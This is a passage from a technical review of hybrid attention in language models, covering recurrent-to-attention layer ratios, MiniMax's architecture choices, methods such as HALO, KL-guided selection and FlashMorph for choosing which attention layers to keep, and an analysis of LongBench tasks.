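At a much larger scale, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, chose ratios for the Ring-linear models by fitting curves of training loss against computation. Hybrids had lower loss than full-attention models trained with the same amount of computation, and seven Lightning Attention layers per full-attention layer worked well when that amount was large. They used this ratio in the 104-billion-parameter Ring-flash-linear-2.0, which has 32 layers, and a ratio of four to one in the 16-billion-parameter Ring-mini-linear-2.0, which has 20, so each model has four full-attention layers.

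Training loss is a poor guide to how many attention layers a model needs for retrieval. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, even a pure Mamba-2 model was within 0.01 of the transformer's loss but struggled with retrieval over long distances.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

Han and colleagues also state that hybrids match and even surpass full attention in retrieval. They cite an earlier paper, probably the report on MiniMax-01. That model is a large hybrid with about seven Lightning Attention layers per full-attention layer. Its developer, MiniMax, kept the hybrid design in its M1 model but switched to full attention in all 62 layers of M2.

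MiniMax's head of pretraining, Sun, explained the company's choice of full attention for M2 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, published on October 30, 2025 (MiniMax, 2025). Sun recalls that the company's earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on MMLU, two other reasoning benchmarks and LongBench, but showed clear deficits in complex multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The team devised proxy tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but could not be sure that the tests would predict performance in still larger models.

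Practical obstacles also influenced the decision. Sun says that recurrent states were more sensitive to low numerical precision and that the software for reusing the stored state of a repeated prompt was less mature. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but a company gets that saving only after solving such problems.

MiniMax tested a different kind of hybrid, which mixes full attention with sliding-window attention. Its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes attempts to adapt the model to several such mixtures, with hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of further training. At 32,000 tokens, the hybrid and the full-attention model both scored 99% on RULER's needle test with several queries and on its task of finding common words. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 93% on the needle test,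 compared with 99% for the full-attention model, and 72% on the common-words task, compared with 90%. Their MMLU scores were nearly equal, at 85.6 and 85.5.

The hybrid also did worse on some practical tasks. After finetuning, it solved 50.2% of software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.7% for full attention, and 21.0% of telecom customer-service tasks, compared with 32.5%. It did better on the retail version of the customer-service test, solving 67.5% of tasks compared with 62.3%.

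These numbers do not establish how well recurrent hybrids retrieve, because recurrent layers are not limited to a window. MiniMax reported that its recurrent hybrid was weak at multi-step reasoning but did not publish comparable scores. This weakness is consistent with the theoretical result that chained lookups are harder for a model with little attention, but it could have other causes in larger models.

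Xiaomi reached the opposite conclusion about sliding windows. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), hybrids that use them match or surpass full attention when each head has a learned term that lets it give little or no weight to any token. Sun writes that MiniMax's failure was unrelated to this kind of mechanism.

MiniMax has since changed course again. Its M3 model limits how many tokens attention reads, using a method that Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*:

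1. The layer divides the input into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small added component scores each earlier token against the current one. Each block receives the score of its best token.
3. The layer applies ordinary softmax attention to the 16 best blocks, or at most 2,048 tokens. The block that contains the current token always has a place among them.

This method saves computation but keeps every token in the KV cache, so a passage that one query skips remains available to the next. MiniMax says that M3, with a context of one million tokens, uses a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token.

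Lai and colleagues converted full attention to sparse attention in a 109-billion-parameter model, then trained it on longer texts. The converted model scored 72.1% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0% for full attention. On the document retrieval and ranking part of another benchmark, HELMET, it scored 32.5, against 34.6 for full attention. Lai and colleagues list closing the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

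Other developers have continued with recurrent hybrids. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases from 14 families up to September 2026 and found that designs were becoming more diverse and more models were mixing layer types. The leading open-weight models still had some mechanism for looking up individual tokens.

### Ratios in released models

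Most of the layer counts below come from Raschka. The Ring-linear counts come from Han and colleagues, and the Granite 4.0 counts are for the two sizes that Zeng and colleagues studied.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Full-attention layers | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
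| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Ring-flash-linear-2.0 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Granite 4.0 | 36 | 4 | 9 |

The Ring-linear team later used seven recurrent layers per attention layer again in Ling 2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Ling 2.5 and Kimi Linear store keys and values in compressed form, but their attention layers can still look up every earlier token.

Published layer counts are not always comparable. Nvidia describes Nemotron 3 Nano as a 52-layer model, but 23 of those are feed-forward layers, which most other developers count as part of the preceding layer. Its six attention layers are 12% of the 52 layers but 21% of the 29 that mix information between tokens.

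These hybrids range from about three to nine recurrent layers per attention layer, but they also differ in training data, size and recurrent design, so we can't conclude that models retrieve equally well at every ratio. As Raschka notes, nobody can attribute a model's quality to its ratio without a matched comparison.

### Why conversion may need a larger budget

Li and colleagues also converted models to Qwen3.5's layout, in which every fourth layer keeps full attention. The Llama hybrid scored 46.1% on RULER, compared with 89.3% for the original model, and the Qwen hybrid scored 69.0%, compared with 91.7%. Even when half of all layers kept full attention, at regular intervals, the Llama hybrid scored 72.6% and the Qwen hybrid 80.3%, less than each did with a well-chosen quarter.

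Unlike a model trained from scratch, a converted model already has retrieval heads, and keeping attention layers at regular intervals doesn't account for where those heads are. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and 5% of its heads, or about 51, are retrieval heads. If they were spread evenly, keeping attention in eight layers would preserve about 13 of them. The other 38 would lose direct access to the text, and the remaining heads would have to do their retrieval.

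Further training may not easily repair this damage. Sun reports that MiniMax's models formed retrieval heads early in pretraining and that continued training could hardly change them. MiniMax used at least hundreds of billions of tokens for this training, while Li and colleagues' conversion recipe uses 700 million. Keeping more attention layers reduces how much the model has to relearn.

Lai and colleagues compared training a model with sparse attention from the start and converting a full-attention model to it, using the same total of 3 trillion training tokens. On RULER at 8,000 tokens, the model that had sparse attention from the start scored 84.2%, the converted model 77.2% and the full-attention model 79.8%. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 77.5%, 75.7% and 75.0%, in the same order. Conversion did little harm here, perhaps because every layer could still reach distant tokens and the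 existing heads could work much as before.

No published experiment in this group compares the same hybrid trained from scratch and by conversion at a range of budgets, so the size of the extra budget remains uncertain. Part of it may also come from keeping whole layers when only a few heads in each are needed. Bick and colleagues selected heads individually and kept attention in 2% of them.

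## How the attention layers to keep are chosen

Two hybrids with the same number of attention layers can differ by tens of points on retrieval tests, depending on which layers keep attention. Developers who convert a trained model usually decide first how many attention layers to keep, often a quarter of the total, and then choose which ones. Some selection methods use more than a thousand times as much compute as others, and those that use the most do not reliably give the best selection.

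### Choosing K of L layers

Keeping $K$ of $L$ attention layers means picking one of $\binom{L}{K}$ possible sets. There are 1,184,040 ways to keep seven of the 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B, and about 94 million ways to keep nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. The only sure way to compare two sets is to build both hybrids, finish training them and test them. Chen and colleagues report that the training after selection takes about 81 GPU-hours for Qwen3-1.7B, so trying every seven-layer set would take roughly 11,000 GPU-years.

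Scoring each layer separately and keeping the $K$ highest takes less computation. This finds the best set if each layer contributes the same amount regardless of which other layers keep attention. Lan and colleagues, who developed a selection method called FlashMorph, argue that a layer's contribution varies because layers can duplicate or depend on one another. Suppose two layers can each do the same lookup. If a test replaces only one, the other makes up for it, so both look dispensable, but replacing both would destroy the lookup. If the test instead starts with no attention and restores only one layer, both look valuable, even though adding the second to the first would help little.

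Even spacing, such as keeping every fourth layer, involves no scores at all and costs nothing.

### Scoring one layer at a time

The method of Li and colleagues restores layers to a model that has lost all its full attention:

1. Convert every attention layer to a recurrent layer, using 100 million tokens to align the layers' outputs and another 600 million to distil the whole model.
2. Restore full attention in one layer and repeat both training steps. Do this separately for every layer.
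3. On held-out text, measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original's predictions and those of each restored model. A lower divergence gives the layer a higher score.
4. Keep the $K$ layers with the highest scores.

For a 36-layer model, the second step alone takes 36 runs of 700 million tokens each, or about 25 billion tokens in total. Li and colleagues say selection takes 5 to 6 billion, perhaps because they assume the runs stop early. The set of top layers settled long before training ended, and stopping then would have saved 58% to 74% of the tokens.

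They also tried the reverse, starting from the original model and looking for the layers whose conversion did the least harm. With a quarter of the layers keeping attention, this lowered the Llama-3.2-3B hybrid's RULER score from 75.4% to 49.5% and the Qwen2.5-3B hybrid's from 86.3% to 82.6%. Duplicate lookups could explain the loss, since they make important layers look dispensable in an intact model. Restoring layers but scoring them by how closely the layer outputs matched, instead of the final predictions, gave poor results for both hybrids, 41.9% for Llama and 54.1% for Qwen.

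HALO, the conversion method of Chen and colleagues, needs no training to score the layers. It replaces one attention layer of the original model with its recurrent copy and tests the result, $M^{(i)}$, on two groups of tasks. $R$ is the average score on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE, and $C$ is the average on three commonsense and science tests, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The layer's score is

$$s_i = \frac{\max_j R(M^{(j)}) - R(M^{(i)})}{\max_j C(M^{(j)}) - C(M^{(i)}) + \varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}$$

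The numerator is the recall lost by replacing layer $i$, measured against the least harmful replacement, and the denominator is the same loss for commonsense. A layer with a recall loss of 0.20 and a commonsense loss of 0.02 scores about 10. If its commonsense loss is 0.05, it scores only 4. The ratio therefore favours layers that matter mainly for retrieval over layers that matter for everything.

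Dividing by the commonsense loss makes the score unstable for layers that are harmless to replace. The layer with the best commonsense result has a denominator of one millionth. It scores 1,000 and almost certainly comes first if its recall is just 0.001 below the best, but it scores zero and comes last if its recall is also the best. This instability may have affected layer 10 of Qwen3-8B, which Chen and colleagues ranked first of 36 and Lan and colleagues ranked last when they ran HALO's selection for their own comparison. Both groups used Lightning Attention, a recurrent layer whose state fades at a fixed rate, but they trained the recurrent copies on different text.

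### Searching for sets of layers

PostNAS, which Nvidia researchers developed for the Jet-Nemotron models, tests layers in combination. It first uses 50 billion tokens to train a supernet, a single network that can switch between full attention and a mechanism that needs less computation at each layer. A beam search, which extends a few promising partial selections at a time, then looks for the set of full-attention layers that does best on a chosen task.

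*Distill-then-Replace* (2026) also selects layers for a particular task. It trains a linear-attention copy of each attention layer, then replaces the attention layers one at a time while monitoring the score on validation examples. Each score reflects the earlier replacements as well as the new one, but the greedy search does not revisit those earlier choices. A layout tuned to one task may also suit others less well.

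FlashMorph aims to assess all layers together at a small fraction of the cost. Each layer runs both its attention and its recurrent copy, and a gate $\alpha_l$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two outputs:

$$o_l^{\text{mix}} = \alpha_l\, o_l^{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha_l)\, o_l^{\text{rec}}$$

All gates start at 1, which reproduces the original model. Training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the gates, to minimise

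$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} \left\lVert o_l^{\text{mix}} - o_l^{\text{full}} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \alpha_l, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The first term keeps each layer's output close to the original's, and the second pushes every gate towards the recurrent copy. The $K$ layers with the largest gates keep full attention. Each training example hides ten passkeys, each a string of 32 random words, in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of web text. The model has to recite all ten at the end, and the loss counts only its answer tokens.

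Whether the gates capture interactions between layers depends on what each layer receives as input. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, a follow-up paper, state that each layer received the original model's hidden states, not the mixed output of the layers below it. In that case, the loss simplifies to

$$\sum_l \left[ \frac{(1-\alpha_l)^2\, e_l}{L} + \lambda\, \alpha_l \right]$$

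where $e_l$ is the squared difference between the outputs of the recurrent copy and the attention layer. Each gate appears only in its own term, so its best value does not depend on the other gates. Although Lan and colleagues describe the optimisation as joint, FlashMorph would then amount to another single-layer score, which ranks layers by how badly their recurrent copies imitate attention while the model recites a passkey.

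The follow-up method, FlashMorph2, runs actual hybrids during selection:

1. Every layer starts with the same score. At each training step, the method adds random noise to the scores and gives full attention to the $K$ layers with the highest totals.
2. This hybrid processes ordinary web text from the first layer to the last, so errors in early layers affect later ones.
3. Training adjusts both the scores and the model's weights to bring the hybrid's predictions closer to the original's.
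4. After 250 steps, the $K$ layers with the highest scores keep attention. The developers discard the adjusted weights and train the chosen hybrid from the usual starting point.

A layer either has attention or does not, so the loss has no ordinary gradient with respect to the scores. FlashMorph2 approximates the gradient for layer $j$ as $s_j (u_j - \bar u)$. Here $u_j$ estimates how the loss would change if layer $j$ had more attention, $\bar u$ is a weighted average of these estimates over all layers, and $s_j$ is largest for layers near the cut-off. A layer's score rises only if adding attention there helps more than the weighted average, so the limited attention budget is allocated by comparing layers with one another.

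Lan and colleagues compared the cost of selection for Qwen3-1.7B in the FlashMorph paper:

| Method | Selection signal | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNAS | Target task | 50 billion | 2,561 |
| KL-guided | Ordinary text | 20 billion | 1,072 |
| HALO | Recall and commonsense tests | 234 million | 15.4 |
| FlashMorph | Hidden passkeys | 20 million | 2.1 |

FlashMorph's figures exclude the 320 million tokens used to train the recurrent copies, a step the conversion needs anyway. FlashMorph and FlashMorph2 both use 20 million tokens, but FlashMorph2 takes about twice as many GPU-hours.

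### Comparisons in which only the selection differs

To isolate the effect of selection, Lan and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B several times, using the same training and keeping seven attention layers each time. With Lightning Attention in the other layers, the evenly spaced hybrid scored 56.6% on FDA and the FlashMorph hybrid scored 71.6%. Their averages on five commonsense tests were 62.9% and 62.1%, respectively. A developer who checked only the commonsense scores would have had a slight reason to choose the evenly spaced hybrid, despite its much worse retrieval.

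The next table gives average scores on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE for three kinds of recurrent layer:

| Selection | Lightning Attention | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 58.1% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| PostNAS | 65.7% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| KL-guided | 54.5% | 58.7% | 69.6% |
| HALO | 68.1% | 53.1% | 67.9% |
| FlashMorph | 68.1% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

HALO beats even spacing by 10 points with Lightning Attention but trails it by almost 8 with gated linear attention, despite the advantage of a selection score that uses the same three tasks. KL-guided selection falls below even spacing with two of the recurrent designs and comes close to the best score with the third. Only PostNAS and FlashMorph are well ahead of even spacing in every column.

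These averages measure more than lookup. The original model averages 67.9%, slightly less than some of the hybrids, because it scores only 39.8% on SQuAD. The FlashMorph hybrid with Lightning Attention scores 51.1% on SQuAD but 7 points lower than the original on FDA.

Needle tests show larger differences. For these, Lan and colleagues used Lightning Attention with HALO's position encoding, which helps on long inputs. With a 32-digit identifier hidden in essays, the Qwen3-1.7B hybrids scored as follows:

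| Selection | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 58.6% | 16.4% | 27.8% |
| PostNAS | 56.4% | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| KL-guided | 22.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| HALO | 86.4% | 67.4% | 52.8% |
| FlashMorph | 96.6% | 94.4% | 73.2% |

Tests with an easier needle don't show the problem. When the filler was a few repeated sentences, every method scored at least 94% even at 256,000 tokens. When the needle was a 7-digit number hidden in essays, HALO scored 95.2% at that length and FlashMorph scored 88.2%.

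Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-1.7B and averaged three needle tasks. At 256,000 tokens, HALO's layers scored 74.3%, the PostNAS layers 56.2%, evenly spaced layers 50.9% and KL-guided layers 44.3%. KL-guided selection did worse than even spacing at this length in both groups' experiments, although it was by far the best of the methods that Li and colleagues tested on RULER. Li and colleagues used Gated DeltaNet, older models and much shorter inputs.

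### Why the recurrent layer changes the ranking

The layers that KL-guided selection chose may help explain its uneven results. With Lightning Attention, it kept layers 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24 of Qwen3-1.7B, counting from 0, so the first 16 layers had no full attention. With Gated DeltaNet, it kept layers 6 and 11 instead of 22 and 24, and the hybrid's recall was much better. The recurrent design also changed, so this comparison alone cannot show that keeping the two early layers improved recall.

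Two other experiments suggest that concentrating attention late in the network hurts performance on long inputs. When Chen and colleagues spread the attention layers evenly over only the second half of the model, it averaged 42.5% on needle tests at 8,000 tokens, compared with 78.1% when they spread the layers over the whole depth. Lan and colleagues tested a version of FlashMorph2 that scored each layer on the original model's hidden states instead of running the hybrid from end to end. It chose seven of the last eight layers, and the RULER score fell from 74.5% to 44.9%. They attribute the fall to errors that build up across the early recurrent layers before any attention layer can use the text.

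Li and colleagues tested whether layers selected with one recurrent design also work well with another. They chose a quarter of the layers to keep, once with Gated DeltaNet and once with gated linear attention, then used each set in hybrids with gated linear attention. The layers chosen with Gated DeltaNet gave better RULER scores, 69.3% against 65.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and 84.1% against 69.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, even though the other set was chosen with the hybrids' own design. The two sets typically differed in only one to three layers. For this method, selecting with a recurrent layer that has better recall may identify more accurately which attention layers the model needs.

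### FlashMorph2 and the limits of good selection

FlashMorph2 had the highest RULER average in all six combinations of two model sizes and three recurrent designs. Its average over the six was 65.7%, compared with 63.3% for FlashMorph. For Qwen3-1.7B with seven attention layers, the scores were:

| Selection | Lightning Attention | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 60.4% | 61.3% | 67.5% |
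| KL-guided | 47.6% | 50.9% | 71.7% |
| HALO | 63.7% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| FlashMorph | 66.4% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| FlashMorph2 | 69.4% | 67.3% | 74.5% |

HALO and KL-guided selection again do better or worse than even spacing depending on the recurrent layer, so those reversals occur beyond the three recall-heavy tasks. FlashMorph2 also had the highest averages on LongBench and on a set of six recall-heavy tasks.

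The two changes in FlashMorph2 work only together. When selection runs real hybrids without adjusting the weights, the RULER score with Gated DeltaNet is 69.6%, lower than FlashMorph's 73.1%. That version keeps attention layers 0, 1, 2 and 26 instead of 6, 17, 19 and 20. The early layers may seem essential only because the rest of the model has not been adjusted to their replacements.

Careful selection matters most when few attention layers are kept. In the first FlashMorph paper, FlashMorph's lead over other methods was largest with six recurrent layers per attention layer and shrank as the number of attention layers grew. In the second paper, at the same six-to-one ratio, FlashMorph2 beat even spacing by 10.7 points with gated linear attention and 7.9 points with Gated DeltaNet, while several other methods did worse than even spacing. With three recurrent layers per attention layer, its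 lead over even spacing was 6.0 and 7.0 points, respectively. With equal numbers of both kinds of layer, FlashMorph2 scored 76.9% and 80.7%, about a point above FlashMorph.

Even with the best selection method, hybrids score far below the original models on hard lookups. In one RULER task, the filler is other pairs of 32-digit identifiers, so the model must find one exact key among many similar ones. The original Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.4% on it. No hybrid with seven attention layers scored above 12.8%, whichever selection method or recurrent layer it used. The 8-billion-parameter FlashMorph2 hybrid scored 28.6%, while its original scored 100%. On tasks that follow a chain of variable assignments, the original scored 95.7%. FlashMorph2's hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 58.8%, below the KL-guided hybrid's 68.1%.

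### Selecting individual heads

Retrieval-aware distillation, the conversion method of Bick, Xing and Gu, keeps individual attention heads instead of whole layers. It is meant to keep the gather-and-aggregate heads that carry out retrieval.

The method switches off one head of the original model at a time and measures how far accuracy falls on a synthetic dictionary-lookup task. The heads whose removal lowers accuracy most keep full attention. Recurrent heads replace all the others, and the hybrid then learns to imitate the original model. Scoring takes one test run per head and no training.

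Bick and colleagues kept 10 of the 512 attention heads in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Compared with keeping none, this raised the SWDE score from 27.7% to 71.1% and accuracy on key-value retrieval from 13.2% to 99%. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed, as expected from the earlier ablations.

Ten heads also need little cache. The model has 16 layers with 8 key-value heads each, or 128 in total. A hybrid that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers would store keys and values for 32 of these heads, while keeping ten query heads requires at most ten. The saving is smaller than the share of query heads suggests, because each key-value head serves a group of query heads, and its keys and values must be stored even if only one query head in the group is kept.

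The scoring tests heads one at a time, so it can miss heads that compensate for each other, as some do in the complete Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionary prompts are also short and contain the exact key, so a head that matters only across tens of thousands of tokens, or that matches a question to a passage by meaning, could score close to zero and not be kept. Results on SWDE don't rule this out, because that task is close to pure lookup. The near-perfect retrieval score is weak evidence that the model can do other kinds of lookup, because it comes from the kind of task used to select the heads.

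### How far selections agree and carry over

The methods' choices of layers overlap more than one would expect from their scores. For Qwen3-1.7B with Gated DeltaNet, PostNAS, KL-guided selection, HALO, FlashMorph and FlashMorph2 all kept layers 6, 11 and 21. Two random sets of seven layers out of 28 would share fewer than two on average. FlashMorph2 and HALO share only those three layers. FlashMorph2 and KL-guided selection differ in just one layer, 17 in one and 18 in the other, and the two hybrids' RULER scores are 2.7 points apart.

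FlashMorph2's selections are also consistent across the two smaller Qwen3 models, which both have 28 layers. Layers 6, 11, 16, 19, 20 and 21 appear in all six of its selections for these models, whichever recurrent layer it used, and only the seventh layer changes. HALO's selections vary much more. For Qwen3-1.7B, its selections for Lightning Attention and gated linear attention share only three layers. When Lan and colleagues repeated HALO's selection for this model with Lightning Attention, they obtained five of the seven layers that Chen and colleagues had chosen.

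#### Synthetic or ordinary text

Developers must also choose between a synthetic retrieval task and ordinary text for selecting layers. Most words in ordinary text depend mainly on the words just before them, so predicting them may reveal little about long-range lookup. Lan and colleagues trained FlashMorph's gates for Qwen3-0.6B on each kind of data, using hidden passkeys for the retrieval task. The passkey data gave RULER scores only 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary text did (59.0% versus 57.2% with gated linear attention, and 64.7% versus 61.6% with Gated DeltaNet).

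Several baselines in Li and colleagues' experiments skip one layer at a time and differ only in what they measure. When a quarter of the layers kept attention, choosing layers by performance on key-value lookup gave RULER scores of 60.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 75.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, while choosing them by how well the model predicted ordinary text gave 50.1% and 51.0%. When only an eighth kept attention, ordinary text gave the higher scores, 37.7% and 41.3%, compared with 20.3% and 25.4% for key-value lookup.

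The choice of synthetic task matters too. At the quarter budget, choosing layers with a task that requires following chains of assignments gave 20.1% for Llama and 47.8% for Qwen, much worse than key-value lookup. KL-guided selection, which uses ordinary text, beat all of these baselines at both budgets, but it also trains a hybrid for each layer it scores. FlashMorph2 also uses ordinary text and does better than FlashMorph with passkeys. The text therefore seems to matter less than how closely the scoring procedure resembles the final hybrid.

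#### Larger models

Li and colleagues found that KL-guided selection also scored highest at other sizes of Qwen2.5. With a quarter of the attention layers kept, it scored 54.1% on RULER at 1.5 billion parameters and 85.8% at 7 billion. The next-best method, SMART, scored 51.0% and 81.6%. SMART combines a similar score for each layer with rules that spread the kept layers out and protect layers near the input and output.

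FlashMorph's results on larger models are mixed. For Qwen3-8B, its hybrid averaged 71.2% on the three recall-heavy tasks, compared with 65.7% for even spacing and 60.8% for HALO. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, FlashMorph also had the best recall average, at 52.1%, but it did worse than even spacing in 7 of 12 needle comparisons. With a 7-digit number hidden in 128,000 tokens, it scored 21.4%, compared with 35.4% for even spacing and 61.2% for HALO.

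In the 30-billion-parameter model, FlashMorph kept attention in 12 of the 48 layers. Eight of those were among the first nine layers, and none were between layers 26 and 37. Lan and colleagues left PostNAS and KL-guided selection out of the comparisons at 8 and 30 billion parameters because they require too much computation, so how well they work at those sizes is unknown.

#### Repeated runs

Neither FlashMorph paper reports repeated runs with different random seeds, so small differences are hard to interpret. With gated linear attention in Qwen3-1.7B, FlashMorph2 beats FlashMorph by 0.2 points on RULER, which could easily be chance. FlashMorph2's wins in all six combinations are better evidence, although they cover only two closely related models.

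The two papers also give some idea of how much results depend on the setup. They used the same selected layers for the earlier methods but ran the recall tests with different software. For Qwen3-1.7B with Lightning Attention, FlashMorph's lead over even spacing on FDA was 15.0 points in the first paper and 7.8 in the second. HALO led even spacing by 13.9 points in the first paper but had no lead in the second. The unconverted model's score also fell, from 79.0% to 70.8%, so at least part of the difference comes from the test itself.

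During the scoring runs for Qwen2.5-3B, Li and colleagues compared several sets of layers that differed from the best set by a single layer, and the resulting hybrids scored within a point of the best one on RULER. The choice of the last layer therefore seems to matter little once the others are right. Swapping two or three layers for others can lower the score far more, as the 15-point difference between the two selections for gated linear attention showed.

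## What LongBench shows about passage retrieval and other tasks

LongBench reports scores for many tasks separately, so it should show which task depends most on a hybrid model's remaining attention layers. One claim is that it is passage retrieval. When every layer loses most of its KV cache, published scores support this claim for Mistral-7B but contradict it for two LLaMA-3 models. Published scores provide little evidence about recurrent layers because studies of recurrent hybrids tend to omit passage retrieval.

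### The tasks in LongBench

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, assembled 4,750 test items in English, Chinese and program code. The items belong to 21 tasks in six groups:

| Group | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | NarrativeQA, Qasper, MultiFieldQA (English and Chinese) | F1 |
| Questions about several documents | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, DuReader | F1 (ROUGE-L for DuReader) |
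| Summarisation | GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews, VCSUM | ROUGE-L |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | TREC, TriviaQA, SAMSum, LSHT | Accuracy, F1 or ROUGE-L |
| Synthetic tasks | Passage count, passage retrieval (English and Chinese) | Exact match |
| Code completion | LCC, RepoBench-P | Edit similarity |

F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, and edit similarity is based on the number of character changes needed to turn one line of code into another. All three give partial credit, so a vague summary can still get most of the points that a good one would.

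LongBench's English items average 6,711 words. The task averages run from 1,235 words for LCC, where the model writes the next line of a program, to 18,409 for NarrativeQA, whose questions are about books and film scripts. The tasks also differ in where the text needed for the answer appears. A Qasper question can concern any part of a research paper. In TriviaQA, the passage and question come last, after worked examples, so a model with access to only the end of the prompt may still have the evidence it needs.

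### What passage retrieval demands

For each of the 200 English passage retrieval items, Bai and colleagues drew 30 passages at random from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5-Turbo summarise one of them. The prompt begins with a statement that 30 paragraphs and an abstract follow. After the paragraphs and the abstract comes an instruction to give the number of the matching paragraph in the form "Paragraph 1". Items average 9,289 words, or about 300 per passage. The Chinese version works the same way with web text.

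A model that guesses at random among the 30 labels scores about 3.3%. With 200 items, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 3 points, so a difference of one or two points between models could easily be due to chance.

The question comes after the text, as in a needle test, but the summary need not repeat any phrase from the passage, and no sentence stands out from its surroundings as a "special magic number" does. If the model uses the gather-and-aggregate mechanism described earlier, some token has to combine a passage's label with the gist of 300 words, rather than with one value on the same line as in a needle test. The last token then has to match the summary against 30 of these label-and-gist pairs.

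In other respects, the task is easier than a needle test. The answer is one of 30 labels, or less than 5 bits, while a random 7-digit number has about 23. Random Wikipedia passages usually cover unrelated subjects, so a single name in the summary may identify the right one. A rough memory of the 30 topics and their order could therefore suffice, and a recurrent state seems to keep that better than exact strings. The theory of fixed-size memories gives no clear reason to expect passage retrieval to fail before tasks that require exact copying.

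The first results on LongBench showed that full attention does not guarantee a good score. LongChat and Vicuna are finetuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with full attention in every layer. Their context windows are 32,000 and 16,000 tokens, respectively.

| Model | Passage retrieval | GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 77.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 71.0 | 29.5 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 30.5 | 30.8 |
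| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 4.5 | 27.9 |

Vicuna scores barely above guessing on passage retrieval, yet its summaries score nearly as high as those of the other models. Bai and colleagues observed that models tend either to do well on the synthetic tasks or to score close to zero. A model may fail because it cannot find the passage or because it was never trained to carry out this kind of request.

Longer inputs hurt passage retrieval, but they can hurt other tasks proportionally more. On a version of LongBench with evenly distributed input lengths, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 99.0 on passage retrieval for inputs of up to 4,000 words and 66.7 for inputs of more than 8,000. Its score on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, fell from 49.8 to 23.6, a larger relative loss.

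### LightTransfer and the lazy ratio

The most detailed comparison by task comes from a method that turns a trained model into a hybrid without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LightTransfer*, switch some layers to streaming attention, which here keeps the first 4 tokens and the most recent 1,020. To choose these layers, they compute a "lazy ratio" for each layer $i$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{q} \sum_{x} A_i(q, x)$$

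Here $q$ runs over the last $w$ tokens of the prompt, and $x$ runs over the tokens that streaming attention would keep. $A_i(q,x)$ is the attention weight from $q$ to $x$, averaged over the layer's heads. A ratio of 0.95 means that only 5% of the layer's attention goes to the rest of the text. The layers with the lowest ratios keep full attention, and in the LongBench experiments these were half of the layers. The method chooses them separately for each prompt, because which layers are "lazy" depends on the prompt.

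Averaging the lazy ratio over a layer's heads can hide a retrieval head. If 31 of a layer's 32 heads attend only to nearby tokens and the other puts all its weight on a distant passage, the layer's ratio is 31/32, or about 0.97. A layer whose heads each scatter 10% of their weight over the middle of the text has a ratio of 0.90, so it would keep full attention ahead of the layer with the retrieval head, even if it retrieves nothing.

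Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with streaming attention in every layer. They report results for 16 of the 21 tasks and say they picked those 16 at random. Each cell below gives the score with full attention, the score with streaming attention in every layer, and the relative change.

| Task | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 19.1 → 13.1 (−31%) | 29.7 → 22.2 (−25%) | 23.4 → 19.5 (−17%) | 25.6 → 25.4 (−1%) |
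| Qasper | 21.6 → 15.2 (−30%) | 40.5 → 32.1 (−21%) | 32.8 → 17.5 (−47%) | 46.4 → 36.2 (−22%) |
| MultiFieldQA (English) | 36.9 → 26.9 (−27%) | 53.4 → 44.8 (−16%) | 39.6 → 26.1 (−34%) | 51.4 → 34.4 (−33%) |
| HotpotQA | 27.7 → 23.1 (−17%) | 50.0 → 41.7 (−17%) | 44.7 → 36.4 (−19%) | 49.8 → 44.3 (−11%) |
| MuSiQue | 8.6 → 5.5 (−36%) | 29.1 → 23.0 (−21%) | 22.2 → 16.1 (−27%) | 28.8 → 22.7 (−21%) |
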